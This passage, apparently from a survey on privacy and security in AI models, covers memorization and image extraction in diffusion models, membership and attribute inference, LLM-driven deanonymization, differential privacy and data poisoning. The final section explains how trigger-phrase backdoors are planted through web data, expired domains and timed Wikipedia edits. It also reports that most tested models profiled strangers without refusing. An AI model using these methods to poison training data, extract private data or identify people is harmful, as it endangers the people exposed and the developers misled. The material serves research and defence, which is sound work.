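Of the extracted images, 58 per cent mainly showed a recognizable person, 17 per cent were products for sale and 14 per cent were logos or posters. About 35 per cent had an explicit copyright notice restricting their use. All the extracted images were already public, but the same attack on a model trained on medical scans would probably yield those scans. The team sent advance copies of the paper to the developers of the large models they studied.

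The 109 images amount to about 0.03 per cent of the captions tried, but the risk for an average training picture is probably much lower, because the team searched among duplicated pictures, which are far more likely to be memorized. This choice also partly explains why most extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates. The attack misses any picture that the model reproduces fewer than 10 times in 500 attempts. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that extraction attacks of this period depended on outside help, such as known captions, access to the training data or large-scale filtering.

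The team then tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights that was not public at the time. It reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorized more than Stable Diffusion, but Imagen's rate of 2.3 per cent is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's 0.03 per cent, because many of the 350,000 captions used for Stable Diffusion came from less heavily duplicated images.

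The team also tested whether the models reproduced unusual training pictures, defined as those whose CLIP representations were farthest, on average, from those of their 1,000 nearest neighbours. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Three pictures are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a model can memorize a picture without duplicates. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset.

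Ordinary users do not usually type in captions from the training data. For *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared the outputs with about 400 million training images, around 40 per cent of the training data. About 1.2 per cent of the outputs scored above 0.5 on SSCD, a measure of image similarity. The search probably missed some copies because it covered only part of the training data, but some of the matches were false alarms caused by simple textures.

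### Why diffusion models memorize

A model with very little training data can store all of it. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on parts of CIFAR-10 and generated 500 pictures from each. With 100 training pictures, 483 of the outputs were copies. With 500 there were 103 copies, with 1,000 there were 2, and with all 50,000 there were none. Training the 1,000-picture model three times as long raised the number of copies from 2 to 24.

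Duplication has a similar effect to longer training, because the model is trained on the same picture more often. Somepalli and colleagues examined pictures that appeared at least 250 times in part of LAION, the public collection from which Stable Diffusion's training data came. But Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduced only some of them, and only when the captions of the duplicates were also similar.

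To test the effect of captions, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of pictures. Copying was lowest when every picture had the same caption, higher when the captions were random words, and highest when each caption described its picture. Copying also increased as the team added more duplicates of pictures with their captions, but giving each duplicate a different caption reduced it. The team compared a specific caption to a key that retrieves one stored picture.

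Stable Diffusion's handling of short prompts may make this worse. If a prompt has fewer than 77 tokens, the software fills the remaining places by repeating the marker that ends a text. CLIP, which turns each token into a list of numbers, was trained to represent the whole text using only the end marker's list. The denoiser therefore receives a summary of the prompt and dozens of near-copies of it. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, blanked out the lists for the words and still got pictures that looked much like the memorized ones. When they kept only the lists for the words, the resemblance disappeared.

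Kim and No also note that Stable Diffusion v2.1, which does not pad prompts with the end marker, makes far fewer exact copies. This is weaker evidence than their experiments because the developers had also removed duplicates from that model's training data, and either change could explain the drop in copies.

Guidance, the setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt, also contributes. At each step, the software runs the denoiser f with the caption c and again with an empty caption ∅, then exaggerates the difference:

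noise used = f(xₜ, t, ∅) + g · [ f(xₜ, t, c) − f(xₜ, t, ∅) ]

The guidance scale g is often about 7.5. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, worked out what happens when the model has memorized a picture x*. At the first step the input is pure noise, so without a caption the model's estimate of the finished picture is close to μ, the average of the training pictures. With the memorized caption, it can already be close to x*. Guidance then combines the two estimates into approximately

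μ + g · (x* − μ)

The software therefore adds whatever distinguishes x* from the average at about 7.5 times its normal strength. The result becomes part of the input to the next step, where it also moves the captionless estimate towards x*. If both estimates have reached x* by the last step, there is almost no difference left to amplify, and the software outputs x*.

The proof assumes that the denoiser makes the best possible predictions, which a real network only approximates. Kim, Kim and Lee tested the theory on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 446 captions from an existing list of suspected cases, generating 20 pictures from each. For 135 captions, at least one picture scored above 0.7 on SSCD. As the theory predicts, the first-step estimates for these captions were closer to the training pictures than the estimates for the other 311.

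### Cleaning the data and steering the generator

Deduplication has worked better for pictures than it did for text in the Pythia models. Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training data had fewer duplicates, almost never copied the pictures that had been heavily duplicated, although it still copied some others. Varying the captions in the training data reduced copying further.

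Little is known about memorization in newer models. In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.0 with 500 captions associated with memorization in earlier versions. Only 39 gave an SSCD score above even 0.3, but the newer model may have memorized different pictures. Kim and No noted in 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization.

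Retraining a large model is expensive, so many defences work while the model generates a picture. Adding random words to the prompt can stop the model from reproducing a memorized picture. Other methods adjust the numbers that represent the prompt, choose different starting noise or reduce the denoiser's attention to certain tokens. Kim and No propose padding short prompts with exclamation marks and blanking out the end marker.

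Zhao and colleagues developed GUARD, a method that combines attention with guidance. At each step, it looks for tokens that receive unusually high attention and weakens that attention. It then steers the picture towards the prediction made with weakened attention and away from the ordinary prediction. The researchers compared GUARD with earlier methods, using the captions that caused the most copying. The table shows each method's average SSCD score at its most effective setting among those that kept prompt-following above a set minimum.

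| Method | Verbatim copies, v1.4 | Template copies, v1.4 | Template copies, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Random words added to prompt | 0.328 | 0.617 | 0.543 |
| Prompt representation adjusted | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| Attention moved away from end marker and padding | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| Starting noise adjusted | 0.191 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

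Most methods nearly eliminated verbatim copies but did much less against template copies in v1.4. Zhao and colleagues found that the end marker receives unusually high attention when the model copies a whole picture, but not when it copies a template, so a method that always targets this marker misses the tokens responsible for template copying. Lowering the guidance scale alone is not enough either. At a scale of 1, the average score in their test was still 0.571, and image quality suffered.

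### How to tell whether a mitigation works

An average score over the standard test set can make a defence look better than it is, because many of the set's 500 captions barely trigger copying even without one. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, only 72 verbatim and 143 template cases scored above 0.7, and the average over all 500 captions was just 0.524 with no defence. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that including the weak cases gives a "false sense of safety". Kim and No use a stricter set because some of the 500 captions reproduce a picture only from particular starting noise.

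A generator that ignored its prompt would score very well on distance from the training picture, so Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, also measure how well the output follows the prompt. Their method spreads attention over neighbouring tokens and then strengthens the words of the prompt. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, it reached the same SSCD score (0.2265) as a method that adjusts the starting noise, and it scored slightly better for following the prompt (0.273 against 0.265).

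Majhi and Bagchi object that a fixed threshold has no known error rate. A caption describes its picture, so an output will resemble that picture more than it resembles random ones even if the model has memorized nothing. When they ranked pictures against random ones, 596 of 2,365 images that the model had not memorized looked memorized. Instead, they measured the median similarity between an image and the outputs from its captions, then compared it with the same measure for 300 captions whose pictures were not memorized. Their procedure keeps the expected share of false reports to 5 per cent.

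They applied this audit to 61 images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 is known to reproduce and compared the results with the usual rule, which flags an image if any output scores above 0.5.

| Mitigation | Images certified by the audit | Images flagged by the usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 |
| Random words added | 11 | 22 |
| Random numbers added | 10 | 22 |
| Attention rescaled | 6 | 17 |
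| Prompt representation adjusted | 0 | 21 |
| The same, stronger setting | 0 | 9 |

The defences look much more effective in the audit because it measures the typical output, whereas a single close copy is enough to meet the usual rule. The audit's figure matters more to an ordinary user, who generates a few pictures. Occasional copies matter more for extraction, because an attacker can generate hundreds of images from the same prompt and search them for a copy. Majhi and Bagchi stress that such copies can remain even when no images are certified.

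The results also depend on what the test compares. Stable Diffusion 2 often copies a layout shared by many training pictures. An audit that compared each output with a single source picture certified no images, even though 1,184 of 1,576 outputs copied some picture in the candidate set. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with pictures that have few duplicates, because it may be unclear which training picture to compare with the output.

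### Removing pictures from the weights

Methods that act during generation leave the memorized pictures in the model, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone who has the weights can switch these methods off. Pruning seemed to offer a permanent solution. One pruning method, NeMo, deactivates neurons that respond strongly to memorized captions, and another, Wanda, removes individual weights. Both are based on the assumption that a small, identifiable part of the network stores each picture.

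Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, several of whom had developed NeMo, tested this assumption in *Finding Dori* (2026). They pruned Stable Diffusion v1.4, then searched for other inputs that would bring the memorized pictures back. They adjusted the numbers that the text encoder passes to the denoiser, rather than the words of the prompt. Starting from the numbers for the original caption, they took 50 steps to lower the denoiser's loss on the memorized picture, using fresh noise at every step so that the result would work from any initial noise.

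A search of this kind might force a model to draw any picture, so the team tried it on training pictures the model had not memorized. With 50 steps, the search reproduced at most 2 per cent of them. Reliably reproducing an arbitrary picture took more than 500 steps.

The model pruned with NeMo reproduced 20 per cent of the memorized pictures at least once in ten attempts when given the original captions, and 99 per cent when given the adjusted inputs. A picture counted as reproduced if an attempt scored above 0.7. With Wanda, the share rose from 0 to 72 per cent. In Stable Diffusion v2.0, it rose from 6 to 100 per cent with NeMo and from 0 to 53 per cent with Wanda. Removing ten times as many weights with Wanda eliminated the pictures but badly damaged the model's other output.

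The search shows that the pruned weights still contain the memorized picture. It is not extraction as Nasr and colleagues define it, because it needs a copy of the picture, but another method might recover the picture without one.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also found evidence that the network does not store a picture in any one small part. They searched from 100 random starting points for an input that would reproduce one picture, and every search found a different input that worked. The network's activations varied about as much across these inputs as across the captions of 100 different pictures. The pruning methods also selected different weights for different inputs.

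*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) takes the opposite view and suppresses memorization in a few of the network's attention components. It measures success by how closely generated pictures resemble their nearest training pictures. Good scores would not settle the disagreement, because NeMo and Wanda also scored well until Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for other inputs.

Fine-tuning the whole model worked better. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for inputs that reproduced a memorized picture, and trained the model to respond with pictures of similar content that were not copies. They mixed in ordinary training pictures to preserve quality. Afterwards, the search recovered 2 per cent of the memorized pictures in v1.4 and 6 per cent in v2.0, and the models' image quality did not decline. The search recovered 39 per cent after an earlier method for removing individual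 pictures, and 97 to 98 per cent after two methods of concept erasure, which aim to remove whole subjects.

The team tested the fine-tuned models with the same kind of search it had used to train them, so a different search might recover more images. Fine-tuning also requires a list of the images to remove, so a developer must first find out what the model has memorized.

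## Inferring facts about people without copying their data

A model can expose private information without reproducing any of its training data. Membership inference reveals that a particular record was used in training. Chatbots can also perform attribute inference, which means guessing a stranger's age, home city or income from posts that never state them. Membership inference depends on what a model learned from one record, so it needs different defences from attribute inference, which relies on the model's general knowledge.

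### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest membership test uses the loss. Training lowers it on the training examples, so it should be lower on them than on similar examples that the model has never seen. The attacker computes the loss ℓ of a record x under a model f and answers "member" if it is below a chosen threshold τ:

ℓ(x, f) < τ

Like perplexity in the attack on GPT-2, this test doesn't reliably distinguish records the model trained on from records that are easy to predict. A picture of a plain blue sky has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while an unusual picture may have a high loss even if it was in the training data.

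The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for this by measuring how difficult each record is for comparable models. Nasr and colleagues describe its steps in their paper on diffusion models:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which are stand-ins for the target model, each on a different random part of a dataset.
2. The attacker computes the loss of x under every shadow model, and separates the losses of models that trained on x from those of models that did not.
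3. The attacker fits a bell curve (a normal distribution N) to each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
4. The attacker computes the target model's loss on x, written ℓ*, and compares its likelihood under the two curves:

Λ(x) = N(ℓ*; μᵢₙ, σᵢₙ) / N(ℓ*; μₒᵤₜ, σₒᵤₜ)

If Λ is above 1, the loss is more typical of a model that trained on x. An attacker who wants fewer false positives can require a higher ratio. For the blue sky, the two curves almost coincide, so the ratio stays close to 1 and is weak evidence that the picture is a member. The drawback is that the attacker has to train many models and needs data like the target's to do so.

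### Membership inference on small diffusion models

Nasr and colleagues tested LiRA on small diffusion models that they had trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. A diffusion model's loss on a picture depends on how much noise the software adds. The attack worked best between steps 50 and 300 of 1,000. The team suggests this is because removing the noise is easy for any picture when there is very little of it and hard for any picture when there is a great deal. At step 100, the attack identified 71 per cent of the pictures the models had trained on, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The comparable figure for the best image classifiers was below 20 per cent.

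The team then strengthened the attack by averaging the loss over several samples of noise and over each picture and its mirror image, since training had used both. This raised the true positive rate from 7 to 44 per cent at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

How far an attacker can trust a positive result also depends on π, the share of candidates who really are members:

share of positives that are right = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

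TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the experiment, half the pictures were members, but members may be a much smaller share of a real attacker's candidates. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. With a TPR of 71 per cent and an FPR of 1 per cent, the basic attack flags 71 members and 99 non-members, so a positive result is right about 42 per cent of the time. With a TPR of 44 per cent and an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the strengthened attack flags only 44 members but also only about 10 non-members, so a positive result is right about 82 per cent of the time.

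As the generated pictures improved during training, the share of training pictures that the attack identified at a 1 per cent false positive rate rose from 7 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Duplicates were the hardest pictures to classify. If one of two identical pictures is in the training data and the other is not, the correct answer is unclear.

### Why results on language models are disputed

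Language models have been much harder to attack. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. In most settings, the attacks barely did better than guessing.

Duan and colleagues give two explanations. First, a language model trains on an enormous amount of text but on each passage only a few times, often just once, so a single passage has little effect on the weights. Second, the border between members and non-members is unclear, because a web page missing from the training data may share many sentences with pages in it, through quotation or copying.

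Duan and colleagues attribute the good results reported in some earlier papers to members and non-members that came from different periods. For example, the WikiMIA test set used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. An attack can separate these groups by the events and phrases they mention. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das, Zhang and Tramèr demonstrated the problem with a program that only counted words. Without access to any language model, it identified 94.7 per cent of the members at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, far more than the best published attack on that test set.

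Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test using models whose developers had published the training data, the order in which it was used, and copies of the model saved during training. They took a copy saved partway through and treated text used before that point as members and text used after it as non-members. The developers had shuffled the text, so the two groups should differ only by chance.

They reported the results as AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Programs that saw only the text scored between 0.490 and 0.505, which confirmed that the groups were alike. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

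### Stronger attacks on language models

Unlike LiRA, none of those six attacks involves training reference models for comparison. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion weights to test whether LiRA would succeed where attacks that need less compute had failed.

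The attack had only modest success. When models trained for one pass over an amount of text typical for their size, the attack's highest AUC was 0.699, against a model with 85 million weights. Against the largest model, its AUC was 0.553. More passes made the attack stronger. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be training data were easy to extract. Of these, 713 were in the training data. Even the most extractable of them would have taken about 230,000 attempts to generate with 90 per cent probability. An attack can therefore identify a text as training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

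*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) comes closer to a real product. In it, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert into the training data. The institute's own model, which had seen the same data in the same order except for these insertions, served as the reference. The score of a document d was

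s(d) = L_target(d) − L_reference(d)

where L is the average log-probability that a model gives to the document's tokens.

In 4,832 pairs, the inserted document was new to the model and appeared only once. It scored higher than its partner in 85.4 per cent of these pairs, so a single exposure had a measurable effect. But the average difference was only 0.0221, equivalent to raising each token's probability by about 2 per cent, and it varied widely between documents. The AUC was 0.767, and the attack identified 3.8 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If 1 candidate in 100 were a member, a positive result would be correct about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the basic attack on diffusion models.

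No real attacker would have such a good reference model. A reference model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.745. The AUC fell to 0.603 when the reference was the published model from before the final stage, and the best attack without a reference model reached 0.566.

Training on similar documents also complicates the comparison. Scientific papers from the website arXiv that the team had not inserted still scored 0.0421 on average, because the model had trained on thousands of other arXiv papers. Insertion added only 0.0232 to the score. Without comparable papers that the model did not train on, someone could easily mistake the effect of training on similar papers for proof that the model trained on a particular one.

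The evidence was much stronger in some cases. Among arXiv papers, at a 1 per cent false positive rate, the attack caught 6 per cent of members after one exposure, 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight, although each group had only about 100 pairs. For short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, it caught 52 per cent after one exposure when the team set a separate threshold for each source.

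Training on a collection of documents was even easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test at the usual 5 per cent level had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. A publisher can therefore test for its whole archive more reliably than a person can test for one page, provided that the publisher has comparable documents that were certainly not in the training data. After the model was turned into a chatbot, 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

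### Guessing personal details from ordinary text

In attribute inference, an attacker gives a chatbot some text that a person wrote and asks what the text suggests about them. This can work even if the person's data was not in the training set. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where this unusual traffic manoeuvre is common.

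Several weak clues can together suggest a person's location and age. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) discusses a post that mentions traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", a crowded mall before evening prayer, and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The place names point to Doha, and the school memory suggests an age of about 28 to 33.

Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles, asking them to infer eight attributes, including location, income, age and place of birth. The best model's first guess was correct about 85 per cent of the time, and its top three guesses included the correct answer about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers determined the correct answers by reading the profiles, so these figures partly measure agreement with human judges. The judges could also use search engines and see which forums the comments came from. The models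 did nearly as well without this help, at about a hundredth of the cost.

Later measurements have been similar. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to compare several methods. On synthetic profiles with eight attributes, success rates were 86.7 to 88.7 per cent. The team also tested the methods on the posts of 208 real Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in tags beside their usernames, after removing comments that gave the answer directly. When GPT-4o received a user's whole history in one prompt, the method Staab and colleagues had used, it was right 92.1 per cent of the time, but seven histories were too long for it. GraphProfiler, which first organizes the posts into a network of linked facts, handled every user and was right 84.6 per cent of the time.

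These tests count an age range as correct if it contains the true age, and guesses about sex are often right by chance. The small number of posts needed is more telling than the accuracy scores. GraphProfiler typically cited only about 3 per cent of a user's posts as evidence. Given only those posts, GPT-4o still got 51.9 per cent of the answers right, compared with 7.5 per cent when given the same number of randomly chosen posts.

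Models can also infer facts about people from text those people didn't write. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) used the adverts that people saw online. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated age more accurately than human judges, with an average error of 1.15 against 1.58 on the study's scale. Neither the models nor the humans estimated income well.

### From a profile to a name

A few attributes can identify someone. Sweeney found that postcode, date of birth and sex singled out 87 per cent of the US population. Matching a profile to a name used to take structured data or hours of investigation, which protected most people who wrote under a pseudonym.

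Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the task of identifying people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of their posts. An LLM agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67 per cent) and gave wrong names for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

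People who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying hard to hide, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of truly pseudonymous users. Lermen and colleagues argue that it would not make more wrong guesses about them, because a well-calibrated attacker can decline to answer when unsure. They also tested the agent on transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, but they could not fully verify the matches. They did not publish the agent or its prompts.

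### How differential privacy limits what a model learns from one record

Differential privacy, the limit on how much one record can change a trained model, has an exact definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. If ε and δ were both 0, the record would not affect them. A larger ε allows the record more influence, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the bound set by ε fails.

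The definition directly limits membership inference. Suppose S contains all the models for which an attack would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so if δ is negligible, an attack with a false positive rate of 1 per cent can identify at most about 7.4 per cent of members. If 1 candidate in 100 is a member, at most about 7 per cent of the attack's positive results are correct.

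The same reasoning applies to extraction. If a private phone number appears in only one record, a model trained without that record could output the number only by chance. Adding the record can raise that tiny probability to at most 7.4 times its original value, plus δ.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the model updates its weights. In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for each example, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the loss. It then averages the gradients over a batch of examples. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so leave a clear trace in the weights. Private training replaces the average with

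g = (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σ · C · z ]

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i, B is the batch size and z is random noise. The software first clips the gradients, shrinking any longer than C to limit each example's influence. It then adds noise in proportion to C, which makes it hard to tell whether any particular example was in the batch. Each update can still reveal a little about the training data, and an accounting method adds up the total privacy loss.

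Clipping and noise also remove useful information. When Nasr and colleagues tried the method on their diffusion models in 2023, training failed even with ε around 50, which allows a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ and so provides almost no privacy guarantee. Training also failed with clipping or noise alone.

### A language model with a privacy guarantee

Google has since trained a language model with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which has 1 billion weights and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 updates, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. Large batches help because they spread the noise over more examples.

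The table compares VaultGemma's benchmark scores with those of two models that lack the guarantee. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.78 | 39.09 | 11.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.34 | 61.04 | 39.75 |
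| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.10 | 47.91 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that the private model, VaultGemma, is roughly five years behind ordinary ones. Privacy explains only part of its gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and older training recipe of Gemma 2. The largest loss is in factual knowledge, as one would expect from a method that limits how much a model can learn from any one text.

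Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models state false facts in place of those they failed to learn. The team fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model, on Wikipedia articles and had it write about recent AI topics. An automated check found 37.7 per cent of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent after private fine-tuning with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. Human judges also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. Private models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data.

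VaultGemma showed no sign of memorization when Sinha and colleagues ran the standard 50-token completion test on about a million training passages. It completed none of them, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model had completed some.

However, the guarantee applies to a sequence, not to a person or a fact. A document could appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data, and each copy counts separately. For seven copies, the general bound on the multiplying factor rises from 7.4 to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The guarantee is similarly weak for someone whose address appears on many different web pages, even if the model never reveals the address.

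### Why private training does not prevent attribute inference

Differential privacy limits the difference between a model trained on a record and one trained without it. If a person's posts were never in the training data, there is no difference to limit, but an attacker can still paste those posts into the chatbot. Staab and colleagues point out that memorization threatens only what is in the training data, while a model can draw inferences from any text it is given.

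The guess about Melbourne depends on knowing where drivers make hook turns. A model can learn this from many other documents, so the guess would not depend on the posts even if they were in the training data. Private training is designed to preserve such widely repeated knowledge. A privately trained model may guess less accurately because it is less capable, but private training does not guarantee that.

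Defences therefore have to address the text or how people use the model. Removing names and cities is not enough, because a distinctive landmark can still reveal the city, as *Beyond PII* (2025) notes. After Staab and colleagues ran their profiles through a commercial anonymization tool, the models could still infer many attributes from local slang and context. Most of the models they tested also did not refuse requests to profile someone.

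Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Right Tool for the Job* that engineers have long lists of privacy threats and defences, but little guidance on which defence suits which threat. For attribute inference, Khan and colleagues suggest rewriting only the few posts that reveal the most. In their tests, removing the posts that GraphProfiler cited reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random. But they warn that the same clue may recur elsewhere in a long posting history, so editing the cited posts may not remove it.

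## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning changes a model through its training data, whereas prompt injection works through content the model processes during use. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, which ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

An attacker can plant a backdoor through ordinary training by supplying documents in which the same kind of text always follows a rare phrase. Training on these documents makes the model more likely to produce that kind of text after the phrase. Because the phrase hardly occurs elsewhere, the model's other answers stay much the same. Anyone who later gets the phrase into the model's input triggers the behaviour.

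### Two routes into the training data

The public web is the more open route, because anyone can publish on it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The audit found content from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network's operators want to influence chatbots' answers.

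Text on the web does not automatically reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted reader comment would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering:

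0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13 per cent of attempts would therefore succeed, so placing 250 poisoned documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Automated commenting software could make that many. The team posted nothing on real websites, and the estimate leaves out spam protection that does not show in a page's code. It also applies only to the filters used for the open dataset Dolma 3.

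Attackers' other route is through fine-tuning data or finished model files that developers get from someone else. Contractors often supply fine-tuning examples, and one of those contractors could be an attacker. People also share adapters, small sets of extra weights that give a model a new skill or style. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes how a malicious adapter can keep its backdoor when users merge it with harmless ones.

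A downloaded model file can also contain ordinary malware, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from poisoned weights, because malware scanners can look for malicious code but not for behaviour that a model has learned. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend digitally signed files. A signature proves who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the publisher may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

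### Expired domains and timed edits

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do it.

One way to poison training data is to buy expired web domains. Collections such as LAION-400M contain captions and web addresses but no pictures, so each user has to download the pictures. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

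The team bought several such domains and returned an error message in place of the pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads, across ten datasets, that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

The other method used Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but many models train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. A malicious edit made just before the software copies an article stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Because the copying followed a predictable schedule, the team estimated that an attacker could have placed edits in 6.5 per cent of English articles and a median of 8.2 per cent across the other languages they studied. They made no edits, and Wikipedia's limits and bans would probably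 have stopped an attacker from reaching these figures.

The team told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the weakness. They also told researchers at Wikimedia, the organization that hosts Wikipedia, who acknowledged it before the paper came out. Six of the datasets, four of them from LAION, now include cryptographic hashes of their pictures. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Users can discard any picture whose hash does not match the published one. The team added this check to the program that had made about three quarters of the requests they saw. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until moderators had reviewed recent edits.

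### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that the success of a poisoning attack hardly depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. A large model may therefore not be safer just because the poison makes up a smaller share of its data. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text.

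Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic explains that the team chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it directly after pre-training, without fine-tuning.

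The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. By the end of training, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, when a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per weight, which gives 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The share of poison was therefore:

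- 600 million weights: 420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035 per cent
- 13 billion weights: 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016 per cent

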